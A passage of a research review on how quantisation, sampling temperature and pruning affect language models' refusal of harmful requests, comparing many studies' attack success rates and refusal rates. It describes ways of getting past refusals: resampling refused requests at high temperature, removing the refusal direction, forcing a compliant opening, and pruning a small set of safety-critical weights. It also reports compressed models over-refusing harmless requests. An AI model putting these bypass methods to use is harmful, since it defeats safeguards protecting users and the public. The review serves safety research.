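This instability matters because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took requests that each of seven models refused at temperature 0 and drew ten replies to each request at temperature 2.0, twice the highest temperature in Prasad and Pal's study. For between 14.5% and 38.2% of these requests, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal.

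Higher temperature does not always lead to more harmful replies. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at T = 1.0, and suggested that replies at that temperature may have been too incoherent to count as compliance.

Whether temperature is a larger risk than quantisation also depends on the measure. Prasad and Pal judge quantisation mainly by attack success and temperature mainly by instability. Quantisation nearly doubled the share of harmful requests that SmolLM3-3B fulfilled, which is arguably worse than a rise in instability with little change in attack success.

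Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantisation and temperature make each other's effects worse. If quantisation alone added 5 points to the attack success rate and temperature alone added 10, a combined increase of more than 15 would mean that they do. Their index of this effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, so the combined increase was usually smaller than the sum of the separate increases. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports a related result, that quantisation did not change which models had poor accuracy at high temperature.

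### Human ratings of quantised replies

Both sides of the dispute can cite *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025). The team assembled 1,067 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had rated as ones it would probably decline or deflect. Five linguists then rated the replies of four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The linguists' agreement was moderate, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

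| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 90.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 78.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| 16-bit, refusal direction removed | 58.7% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

QUIK rounds most weights to 4 bits but keeps the most important ones at 16. The 4-bit QUIK build was about as safe as the original model. QuIP# mixes the weights to spread out the outliers, then replaces small groups of weights with entries from a stored list. In the 2-bit QuIP# build, unsafe replies nearly doubled, and almost half of the fall in safe replies came from gibberish or repeated text.

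The raters saw only one 4-bit build. The researchers used a judge model for the other methods and for Mistral-7B. The table shows the percentage of replies the judge model labelled safe.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |

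QUIK was the safest 4-bit method on Llama and the least safe on Mistral, where AWQ did best. The reassuring human ratings therefore come from the most favourable 4-bit combination of model and method in the study. On Llama, QuIP# reduced safety almost as much at 4 bits as at 2, and 2-bit AQLM was safer than 4-bit QuIP#, so the number of bits was a poor predictor of how much safety was lost. The judge may have understated the worst losses, because it rated 84.3% of the 2-bit QuIP# replies safe, compared with 78.8% for the human raters.

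Llama was safer than Mistral before quantisation, but it lost more at 4 bits under both AWQ (3.6 points against 1.7) and QuIP# (8.6 against 5.3). This is evidence that strong alignment does not protect a model at 4 bits. Still, even Llama's largest 4-bit loss was less than a third of the 29.8 points it lost when its refusal direction was removed, as scored by the same judge.

Later papers cite the study for different conclusions. Kadadekar cites it as evidence that quantisation can damage safety. Kaya describes a larger version, with 66 quantised variants, as finding that no method is consistently safest. Kaya also groups it with an audit by Hong and colleagues (2024) among studies where the direction of the effect varies. Kharinaev and colleagues themselves report "minimal degradation in safety and trustworthiness" at 4 bits, but conclude that quantised models behave unsafely under rigorous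 testing. Their data show that 4-bit quantisation can leave safety intact, but that some methods lower safety scores by several points and the best method for one model can be the worst for another.

Their study also weakens some of the earlier evidence that quantisation is harmless. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the Llama model scored 73.9% both with and without its refusal direction. Such a test cannot detect lost refusals, yet three of the six earlier quantisation audits they review used only multiple-choice questions.

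### What a lower attack success rate can mean

When a quantised model fulfils fewer harmful requests than its original, the reason may be lost ability. Kharinaev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Belkhiter and colleagues in which quantised models resisted complex jailbreaks better. A weaker model may fail to follow a complicated jailbreak.

Another possible reason is excess refusal. Kaya found that 4-bit quantisation cut the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled from 45.0% to 34.8%. However, the model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, with the refusal rate rising 5.7 points from 9.5%. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. The model seems to have become more sensitive to the style of a jailbreak without becoming better at recognising harm. The result for harmless requests is tentative because Kaya did not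 plan that comparison in advance or correct it for multiple tests.

If these explanations are right, refusals could still survive quantisation, but the seven models in Prasad and Pal's study whose attack success rate held steady or fell may not all have kept their original behaviour. Testing the same quantised models on harmless requests and general ability would distinguish better alignment from excess refusal and lost ability.

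### Severe losses hidden by averages

The main objection to this view is that an average over many models can hide a severe loss in one of them. SmolLM3-3B's attack success rate rose by 17.5 points, but the average would not have changed if the rates of the other eight models had each fallen by about 2.2 points. Prasad and Pal avoid this problem by reporting the exception, but the stability of the other models does not make SmolLM3-3B safer to use.

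In one of Kaya's tests, pooling the results from three models hid an effect that was clear in one of them. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let each model continue. According to the judge model's labels, 4-bit quantisation raised the share of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2% in Qwen2.5-3B, with no significant change in the other two. Across all three models, 138 prompts had a harmful reply only at 4 bits and 112 only in the original. A difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

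Comparing the effect of quantisation with the differences between models can mislead in a similar way. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on requests that violate medical ethics and concludes that the choice of model matters more than precision. At 16 bits, the models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than quantisation caused in any of them. That is useful to someone choosing a model, but anyone who had already chosen Qwen2.5-7B would lose more than a sixth of its refusals by quantising it to 4 bits, which lowered its refusal rate from 37.3% to 30.7%.

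## Whether the rounding error itself or any equal disturbance shifts refusal

Quantisation to 4 bits has weakened refusal in some tests, strengthened it in others and often left it unchanged. The results may vary because models react differently to damage. Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would then shift a given model's refusals in the same direction, and testing one 4-bit build would reveal a good deal about the model's other 4-bit builds. Alternatively, the direction may depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs from build to build, so each build would need its own test.

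### How likely a decision is to flip

Suppose a request has margin m (the refusing token's score minus the compliant one's), and quantisation adds random noise to that margin with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that the decision flips is

Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

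| Size of the margin | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 31% |
| σ | 16% |
| 2σ | 2.3% |
| 4σ | 0.003% |

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this formula on reward models, which score replies so that a developer can pick the better of two. They quantised models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to 4 bits and counted "flips", the pairs in which the preferred reply changed. In every set-up, at least 89% of flips came from pairs with a margin below 2σ. The share of pairs with margins this small fell from 24.9% in the smallest model to 7.0% in the largest of the same family, which helps explain why flips are more common in small models.

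The formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 set-ups with reward models, typically by 20% to 45%. It worked less well for chat models acting as judges, whose task is closer to deciding whether to refuse. For one 3-billion-weight Qwen judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, many of them at margins of 3σ to 5σ. The formula is therefore a better guide to which refusals are most at risk than to how many will flip.

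Other studies support this pattern. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested two language models that fill in many tokens at once. When the original margin was below 0.1, 4-bit quantisation flipped 47% of token choices in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% that the formula predicts for a tie. By contrast, the larger model tested by Blagojevich and Sunderland gave its answer a probability of at least 90% on 19,233 questions. Neither 8-bit build changed any of those answers, while Q4_K_M changed four and NVFP4 changed 28.

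*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of flips depends on how many margins lie near zero. The proportion near zero varies with the prompts. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested Laya, a 421-million-weight model that picks one of several listed options. On questions like those in its training data, 4% of margins were below 1, and 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of answers. On public benchmark questions, 59% of margins were below 1, and the same rounding changed 21.4% of answers. Two audits of the same build could similarly disagree if one used plainly harmful requests and the other borderline ones.

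### When flips cancel and when they do not

Many decisions can change while average accuracy stays almost the same. In one reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested, quantisation changed 119 of 2,985 choices. Sixty went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%.

Flips in the two directions cancel only if the model refuses about as many borderline requests as it fulfils. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 borderline requests and fulfils the other 30. If noise flips half of each group, 35 refusals become compliant answers and 15 compliant answers become refusals, so refusals fall from 70 to 50. Random noise could therefore weaken refusal in a model that refuses most borderline requests and strengthen it in one that fulfils most of them. Any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect.

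Shewale and colleagues tested how well reward models could tell correct mathematical solutions from persuasive wrong ones. Among models with fewer than 8 billion weights, plain 4-bit rounding made 146 selections worse and 54 better. The researchers attribute the imbalance to the models having been right more often than wrong before rounding, which left more selections that could get worse.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that call software tools, arguing that quantisation mostly adds failures where the original model already has some. The evidence for models that rarely fail is mixed. One Qwen model with a failure rate of 0.38% got 0.09 points worse, but another with a rate of 0.26% got 0.95 points worse.

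### A push in one direction

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) give a different account of margins in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. As Khan and Tiwari summarise it, quantisation changes a margin m to approximately

m′ ≈ c·m + b

where c was usually below 1 in the 16 language models studied. Shrinkage alone flips nothing. With c = 0.8 and b = 0, a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.4, which is still a refusal but one that noise can flip more easily. The offset b can change the overall rate by itself. With c = 1 and b = −0.5, every refusal with a margin below 0.5 becomes a compliant answer, and no compliant answer becomes a refusal.

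When Khan and Tiwari fitted this line to Laya, they found an offset and almost no shrinkage. The slope c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 from 8 bits down to 3, while the offset b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −0.43 at 4 and −1.23 at 3. However, they measured the lead of whichever option the original model preferred. A negative offset therefore means that the lead fell for preferred answers of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether a chat model would refuse more or less.

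### Two opposite shifts in small chat models

Kaya first identified which of three models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, showed a shift in refusal, then compared real rounding errors with artificial ones of the same size. The main 4-bit builds came from mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers, which by default groups weights in sets of 64 and rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Every model always output its highest-scoring token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

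Kaya used two tests. The first used 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply prefilled. Kaya took those tokens from a copy of each model with its refusal direction removed. The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model start its own reply. Kaya had already seen a shift on 200 similar prompts and set these 400 aside to confirm it.

#### The 8-bit comparison

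The 8-bit builds provided a baseline for harmless variation. Running the same original model twice gave identical text, but the 8-bit builds exactly reproduced only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three models' replies. The judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests. Changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so the share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, and none of the three differences was statistically significant. A single reply that turns harmful after quantisation is therefore weak evidence of a general loss of refusal, and Kaya looked instead for changes in the overall rate of harmful replies.

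#### The 4-bit results

The table shows how 4-bit quantisation changed the share of requests fulfilled, in percentage points, according to the judge model.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced compliant opening | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts, free opening | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's rise and Llama-3.2-3B's fall were significant after correction for multiple tests. For Llama, 54 prompts succeeded only against the original and 13 only against the 4-bit build. Llama's compliance also fell by 5.0 points on a separate set of harmful requests. Qwen3-4B's rise shrank from 10.0 points on the first 200 jailbreak prompts to 3.8 on the 400 new ones, which shows that small samples can mislead.

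Based on human labels, Qwen2.5-3B's rise was 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), three times the judge's figure. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge had reached different verdicts, plus 50 of the other 461. In the 101 pairs, only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 and only the original reply in nine. That difference of 25 accounts for 4.4 points. The other 15 come from scaling up the results for the 50 sampled pairs to all 461, where a single label could move the estimate by 2.8 points. The labels are therefore good evidence of the direction of the shift but not of its size. Kaya was the only labeller, though he or she did not know which build had produced each reply.

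Both shifts depended on how the reply began. When Kaya forced replies to the jailbreak prompts to begin with "Sure, here is", Llama's fall shrank to 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Quantisation had apparently changed how Llama opened its reply. Qwen2.5-3B also showed no significant shift in that test, so its rise may occur only with a more strongly compliant opening, a different kind of request, or both.

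### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled errors

Let W be the original weights and E the rounding errors, so that the quantised weights equal W + E. Kaya built 16-bit models that changed the weights by equally large amounts in other patterns:

- The mirrored build, W − E, reverses the sign of every error.
- Three shuffled builds keep the same errors but rearrange them within each group of 64 weights.
- Three Gaussian builds replace the errors with random noise of the same overall size in each row.

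One more build used half the real rounding error, and another used twice as much as the real error. A third added the real error to the 16-bit weights, to check that the shifts came from the weights rather than the software that runs 4-bit models. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of requests fulfilled.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
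| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error in 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and Gaussian builds shifted refusal by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. If the models reacted the same way to any disturbance of this size, these builds would have shifted in the same direction as the real one. The mirrored builds moved in the opposite direction to the real ones, although neither result was significant on its own. The shift also grew almost in proportion to the error.

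A simple approximation can explain this pattern. For small errors, the change in a request's margin is about

Δm ≈ Σₖ gₖEₖ

where Eₖ is the error in weight k and gₖ is how strongly that weight affects the margin. Reversing every error reverses Δm, and doubling every error doubles it. All requests meet the same errors, so those that depend on similar weights move in the same direction. That would give a build an offset b even if its rounding errors average zero. Shuffling changes which weights get which errors, so the new push could go either way.

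The results do not show that real rounding shifts refusal more than random noise usually does. Llama's six random builds varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build was less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B, the real build was nearly three standard deviations from the average. Kaya's statistical intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of random patterns, and six patterns are too few to show how unusual the real one is. The experiment does show that the size of the error does not determine the direction of the shift.

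Some of Llama's fall may not depend on the exact pattern of the rounding error. Its shuffled builds shifted by an average of −4.8 points, about half the real shift, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of the shift does not reverse when the error is reversed. The controls cover only two combinations of model and test, so they do not show how larger models behave or what happens under random sampling.

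### Why fewer successful jailbreaks did not make Llama safer

Llama's 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. An offset that raises the margin of every jailbreak-style request would have both effects.

Qwen3-4B seems to have moved the other way, toward fewer refusals. Its refusals of harmless requests in jailbreak style fell from 21.0% to 12.4%, while its compliance with harmful ones rose by 3.8 points, though that rise is uncertain. Qwen2.5-3B's refusals of plainly worded harmless requests fell from 26.0% to 19.6%, but the change was not significant after correction. Both Qwen builds would look like improvements if only harmless requests were tested, as would Llama if only jailbreaks were.

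### Why perplexity and bit width miss these shifts

Kaya measured general damage by each build's perplexity on the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The half-error Llama build's perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, yet it fulfilled 5.8 points fewer jailbreak requests. Among the three models' full 4-bit builds, Llama's had the largest significant shift and the smallest rise in perplexity, about 4%. MXFP4 raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30% without making the model noticeably more compliant after a forced opening.

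Perplexity averages over every token of a harmless reply, while a refusal can depend on the first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request. Either can therefore change without much change in the other, as Xu and colleagues also found when they quantised the key-value cache.

The number of bits per weight was no better a guide. Changes in this table are again in percentage points of requests fulfilled.

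| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M left Qwen2.5-3B's compliance unchanged, but an mlx-lm build with smaller quantisation groups raised it by 4.1 points, even though both used 5.0 bits per weight. Q4_K_M's extra half bit therefore does not explain why it had no effect.

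The formats produce very different errors. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the typical similarity to plain rounding's errors was about 0.3 for GPTQ and about 0.1 for MXFP4. This similarity does not predict behaviour, since MXFP4's errors in Llama lowered compliance even more than the default build's did, despite having almost nothing in common with them.

### What the refusal direction explains

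Researchers find the refusal direction by averaging a model's activations on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared the refusal direction before and after compression in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to calculate it. Compressed models fulfilled many more harmful requests when the direction was removed, and refused harmless ones when it was added. A single direction therefore still controlled refusal after compression.

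Quantisation with LLM.int8() and AWQ hardly changed the refusal direction. Its similarity to the original was between 0.990 and 0.996, and it came from the same layer and token position. Pruning changed it much more. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantised models keep their refusals because this direction is almost unchanged. However, they measured attack success only in models whose refusal direction had changed, which excluded all the quantised ones. They relied on earlier studies for the claim that quantised models stay safe.

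Kadadekar's results count against that explanation, because even the builds that lost more than 50 points of refusal had a similarity above 0.97. The arithmetic suggests one reason. Suppose quantisation adds the same vector d to the activations for every request. The new direction is

(μ_harmful + d) − (μ_harmless + d) = r

so its similarity to the original is exactly 1. Yet if d points away from refusal, every request moves towards compliance. Comparing directions cannot detect a push that affects harmful and harmless requests equally.

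Kaya measured how far the activations lie along the original refusal direction just before the reply, or just after the forced opening. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real rounding error moved them 0.80 away from refusal, and the mirrored error moved them 0.13 towards it. In Llama, the real error moved them 0.13 towards refusal, and the mirrored error moved them 0.13 away. All four movements match the changes in behaviour.

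Other builds did not fit this pattern. One Gaussian build of Qwen2.5-3B moved 0.66 away from refusal without becoming noticeably more compliant. On the jailbreak prompts, the real 4-bit Qwen build moved 1.42 away, further than in the forced-opening test, but its compliance did not rise. Llama's double-error build refused the most but moved 0.33 away from refusal. Across all builds, the relationship between movement and behaviour was moderate in Llama and not statistically significant in Qwen2.5-3B. The refusal direction may be part of how rounding changes refusals, but measuring movement along it cannot replace testing the model's replies.

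### The same model in two studies

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B and got conflicting results. In Kadadekar's study, each method lowered refusal by more than 20 points. In Kaya's, AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ lowered compliance by 5.2 points.

One difference between the studies is their prompts. Kadadekar's refusal test used direct harmful requests from AdvBench, while Kaya ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds only on jailbreak prompts, so the studies never gave comparable builds the same kind of prompt. Kaya did test the default 4-bit build on direct requests with no forced opening. The share of harmful replies fell slightly, from 6.4% to 4.4%, so 4-bit quantisation does not always make this model less safe on direct requests.

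The studies also measured different outcomes. Kadadekar counted lost refusals, apparently by checking replies for stock phrases, while Kaya used a judge to assess whether each reply did what the user had asked. A reply that declined in unusual words or made no sense could therefore count as a lost refusal in Kadadekar's study but not as compliance in Kaya's.

The model files also differed, as Kadadekar made them with AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, while Kaya used the mlx-lm versions of AWQ and GPTQ. Different software, settings or calibration text can produce different rounding errors, and Kaya's controls show that equally large errors can change refusals in opposite directions. Still, none of Kaya's artificial errors of normal size changed Llama's refusals by more than 7.3 points. It would be surprising if a different error pattern alone caused a loss of over 20 points, although the different prompts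 make that comparison rough.

A faulty conversion could also explain a change in refusal. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B raised perplexity about 11,000-fold, and keeping some layers at 6 bits did not help, so Kaya excluded the build. Kadadekar's Llama builds cannot have failed that badly, because their quality scores barely changed. But some faults are less obvious. In 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its reply and went on to write the user's next message. The fault mostly remained when Kaya converted the weights back to 16 bits, so it came from the weights.

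The two studies agree more closely on Q4_K_M. Refusal rates hardly changed in Kadadekar's six builds, and Kaya found no significant shift in either of the two models tested. Q4_K_M therefore has the most consistent record of the 4-bit formats in these studies, but eight builds of small models cannot show that it is safe in general.

Prasad and Pal's mixed results for AWQ also fit the idea that each build shifts refusal differently, although they could equally reflect differences between models. To settle the conflict over Llama-3.2-3B, someone could run both researchers' AWQ and GPTQ files on both sets of prompts, using the same software, prompt format and judge. If the large losses appeared only in Kadadekar's files, whichever prompts were used, the conversion would be the cause. If they appeared in both researchers' files but only on direct requests, the prompts would explain the disagreement.

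## Whether pruning weakens or strengthens refusal

Rounding errors from quantisation can weaken or strengthen refusal. Pruning deletes particular weights, so it should weaken refusal if those weights helped the model refuse, and strengthen it if they helped the model comply with harmful requests.

### Heavy pruning compared with quantisation

Quantisation did better than pruning in an early comparison. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) halved the size of three models with 13 billion weights (Llama-2, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model), either by storing the weights in 8 bits or by pruning in the 2:4 pattern. They scored the compressed models from 0 to 100 on general knowledge and on eight aspects of trustworthiness. The table shows changes in points from the original chat models, with negative numbers meaning worse scores.

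| Model | Method | General knowledge | Ethics | Toxicity | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat | Wanda | −17.9 | −31.8 | −31.7 | −5.0 |
| Llama-2 Chat | SparseGPT | −13.3 | −14.8 | −10.2 | −10.6 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 8-bit AWQ | 0.0 | −0.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna | Wanda | −19.0 | +22.3 | +12.4 | −38.0 |
| Vicuna | SparseGPT | −15.2 | +18.2 | +9.3 | −29.3 |
| Vicuna | 8-bit AWQ | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

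Across all six 8-bit builds, the only score that moved by more than 3 points was Vicuna's toxicity score, which improved by 20.1 points under GPTQ. Pruning changed scores far more, but not always in the same direction. Llama-2 Chat got worse on ethics and toxicity, while Vicuna improved on both but got much worse on stereotypes.

This evidence about refusal is indirect, because none of the eight aspects measures how often a model fulfils harmful requests. A model whose general knowledge score has fallen by 18 points may also fail an ethics question because it no longer understands the question. Where a test expected an answer such as "agree" or "disagree", Hong and colleagues counted any other reply as a refusal, and their privacy tests treated refusals as safe, so garbled text could be scored as safe.

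*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested newer models and confirmed that pruning reduces ability more than quantisation does. Removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with Wanda cut its score on school mathematics from 76.8% to 19.5%, and the 2:4 pattern cut it to 4.4%. A 4-bit AWQ build, which is smaller than either, scored 73.3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost less from unstructured pruning, falling from 86.7% to 75.8%. Von Rad and colleagues also conclude that a compressed model can keep its performance without keeping its safety, so a good score on general tests would not show whether it still refuses harmful requests.

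### Broken text that counts as harmless

A pruned model can also appear safer because it no longer writes properly. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They made 35 compressed versions of each model at two sizes, removing between 10% and 60% of the weights in the pruned ones. They then used a classifier to check the models' continuations of provocative prompts for toxic content.

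As pruning increased, the toxicity scores of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell. With magnitude pruning they dropped almost to zero, because the output was no longer language and the classifier detected nothing toxic in it. In multiple-choice tests, the model's preference for stereotyped answers stayed the same or rose as its accuracy fell, except under magnitude pruning.

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of pruning and fine-tuning. They removed half of the weights from Llama-2 7B, either before or after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. A judge model scored the unpruned model's replies 5.93 out of 10. Models pruned before fine-tuning scored between 5.03 and 5.25, and those pruned afterwards scored between 2.14 and 4.12. Toxic continuations were also more common in seven of the eight comparisons when pruning came last, although they never exceeded 0.75% of replies. People who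 prune a finished chat model skip the fine-tuning that would repair some of the damage.

### More refusals after light pruning

The main evidence that pruning can strengthen refusal comes from much lighter pruning. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to prune three chat models with 7 billion weights each. In their main tests, they removed weights only from the attention layers, which let a model relate each token to earlier ones, at settings of 10%, 20% or 30%. Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in a model such as Llama-2-7B, so the 20% setting removed about 6% of the whole model.

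The researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks, from disinformation to drug abuse, and put each one into ten jailbreak templates. The effect of pruning varied between the models:

- Llama-2 Chat refused the most before pruning and gained the most. Its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% and peaked at 20% sparsity. At 30%, the model resisted less well than the original.
- Vicuna improved moderately.
- Mistral Instruct refused the least before pruning and did not improve.

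Removing 20% of the weights in only the attention layers of Llama-2 Chat made it more resistant to jailbreaks than pruning all its layers or only its feed-forward layers did.

Lost ability does not explain why Llama-2 Chat resisted more jailbreaks after pruning. A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, correct answers and incomplete answers, and the researchers counted incomplete answers as successful jailbreaks, so a model that tried to comply and failed would have looked less safe. At 20% sparsity, Llama-2 Chat also scored almost as well as the unpruned model on general knowledge (47.5% against 48.3%) and mathematics (18.2% against 19.7%).

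Two further tests by Hasan and colleagues add little evidence. When they put requests from AdvBench into their templates, the original Llama-2 Chat failed to refuse 21 of 5,720, compared with 14 at 20% sparsity and 25 at 30%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. They also tried GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, but on only ten requests. It succeeded on four against the original model, none at 30% sparsity and four at 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.09.

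The proposed explanation is that the story in a jailbreak distracts a pruned model less. The researchers measured how much of the attention from the harmful task's tokens went to other tokens of that task rather than to the surrounding template. Both this share and the refusal rate rose with pruning and peaked when pruning reached 20%. The pruned model also assigned lower probability to the jailbreak templates than the original did, even though it predicted ordinary text almost as well. Both observations fit the explanation, but neither shows that the change in attention caused the extra refusals.

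The general tests did not include harmless requests written in the same templates. A model that had become more likely to refuse any jailbreak-style prompt would refuse those too, as Kaya found with a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B. The results are good evidence that light pruning can make a well-aligned model refuse more often, but weaker evidence that it helps the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

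### Whether refusal depends on a few weights

If refusal depended on a small set of weights, pruning could destroy it while leaving the rest of the model usable. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such a set in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 Chat. They scored each weight's importance to refusing requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions.

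About 3% of the model's weights mattered for refusals but little for ordinary instructions. Pruning them raised the attack success rate from almost zero to over 90%. Removing less than 1% of the weights was enough to make the model vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original 7-billion-weight model. Guessing on those tests would score about 38%, so a model that falls from 58% to 50% has lost 8 of its 20 points above chance. The attack success rate may be somewhat too high, because Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it gave no useful help.

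Refusal also depends on weights outside this set. The weights that scored highest for refusals were also essential to general ability, and removing them cut accuracy to about 35%, no better than guessing. Recognising a harmful request requires general language ability, so some of the weights behind refusals also serve other tasks. Three per cent of a 7-billion-weight model is still about 200 million weights.

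Another experiment helps explain why pruning can strengthen or weaken refusal. The outcome depended on which weights the researchers removed, as well as how many. When they removed the weights least important to refusal, the 7-billion-weight model became slightly more resistant to attacks and its accuracy stayed largely stable. When they removed weights at random, refusals weakened, and accuracy fell below 50% once 10% of the weights were gone.

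Ordinary pruning does not target the weights that matter mainly for refusals, but they may score low on general web text, in which case Wanda would remove many of them. If they were spread evenly through the bottom half of the ranking, pruning 10% of the model's weights would remove 20% of them, and pruning 50% would remove them all. If they were spread evenly through the whole ranking, the same pruning levels would remove 10% and 50% of them, respectively. Measuring where these weights rank on Wanda's usual calibration text would show which case is closer to the truth.

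### Weights that produce harmful text

A model may also have weights that help it write harmful answers, which is a different job from deciding whether to refuse. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that a very small set has a large influence. They collected harmful replies from jailbroken copies of Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights. They then gave each weight w a score:

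I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

L is lower when the model assigns the harmful reply a higher probability, and ∂L/∂w is how fast L changes as the weight w increases. Setting w to zero changes L by about −I(w). If w is 0.2 and ∂L/∂w is −3, the score I(w) is 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6, so deleting the weight raises L by about 0.6 and makes the harmful reply less probable. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were important for ordinary tasks.

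Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in the Llama model) sharply reduced harmful answers under eight kinds of jailbreak. Deleting random weights of similar size did not have this effect. The pruned models went back to refusing even when the researchers supplied the opening of a compliant answer.

The same weights contributed to several kinds of harmful output. Deleting the weights identified using malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the weights identified for malware overlapped substantially with those for physical harm, but the weights for harmful content had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions.

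Alignment training seems to create this separation. In models without this training, Orgad and colleagues generally could not reduce harmful answers without a comparable loss of ability. They also tested OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of training and found that the separation grew gradually, becoming clear once the model was trained to prefer aligned replies to misaligned ones. Each later version had also had more training of other kinds, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment training.

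Some of the improvement came from extra caution. The pruned models refused more harmless requests, including questions about personal finance, and got worse at following instructions. But caution cannot account for all of it, because when the researchers also disabled refusal, the models still produced far fewer useful harmful answers and often wrote incoherent text instead.

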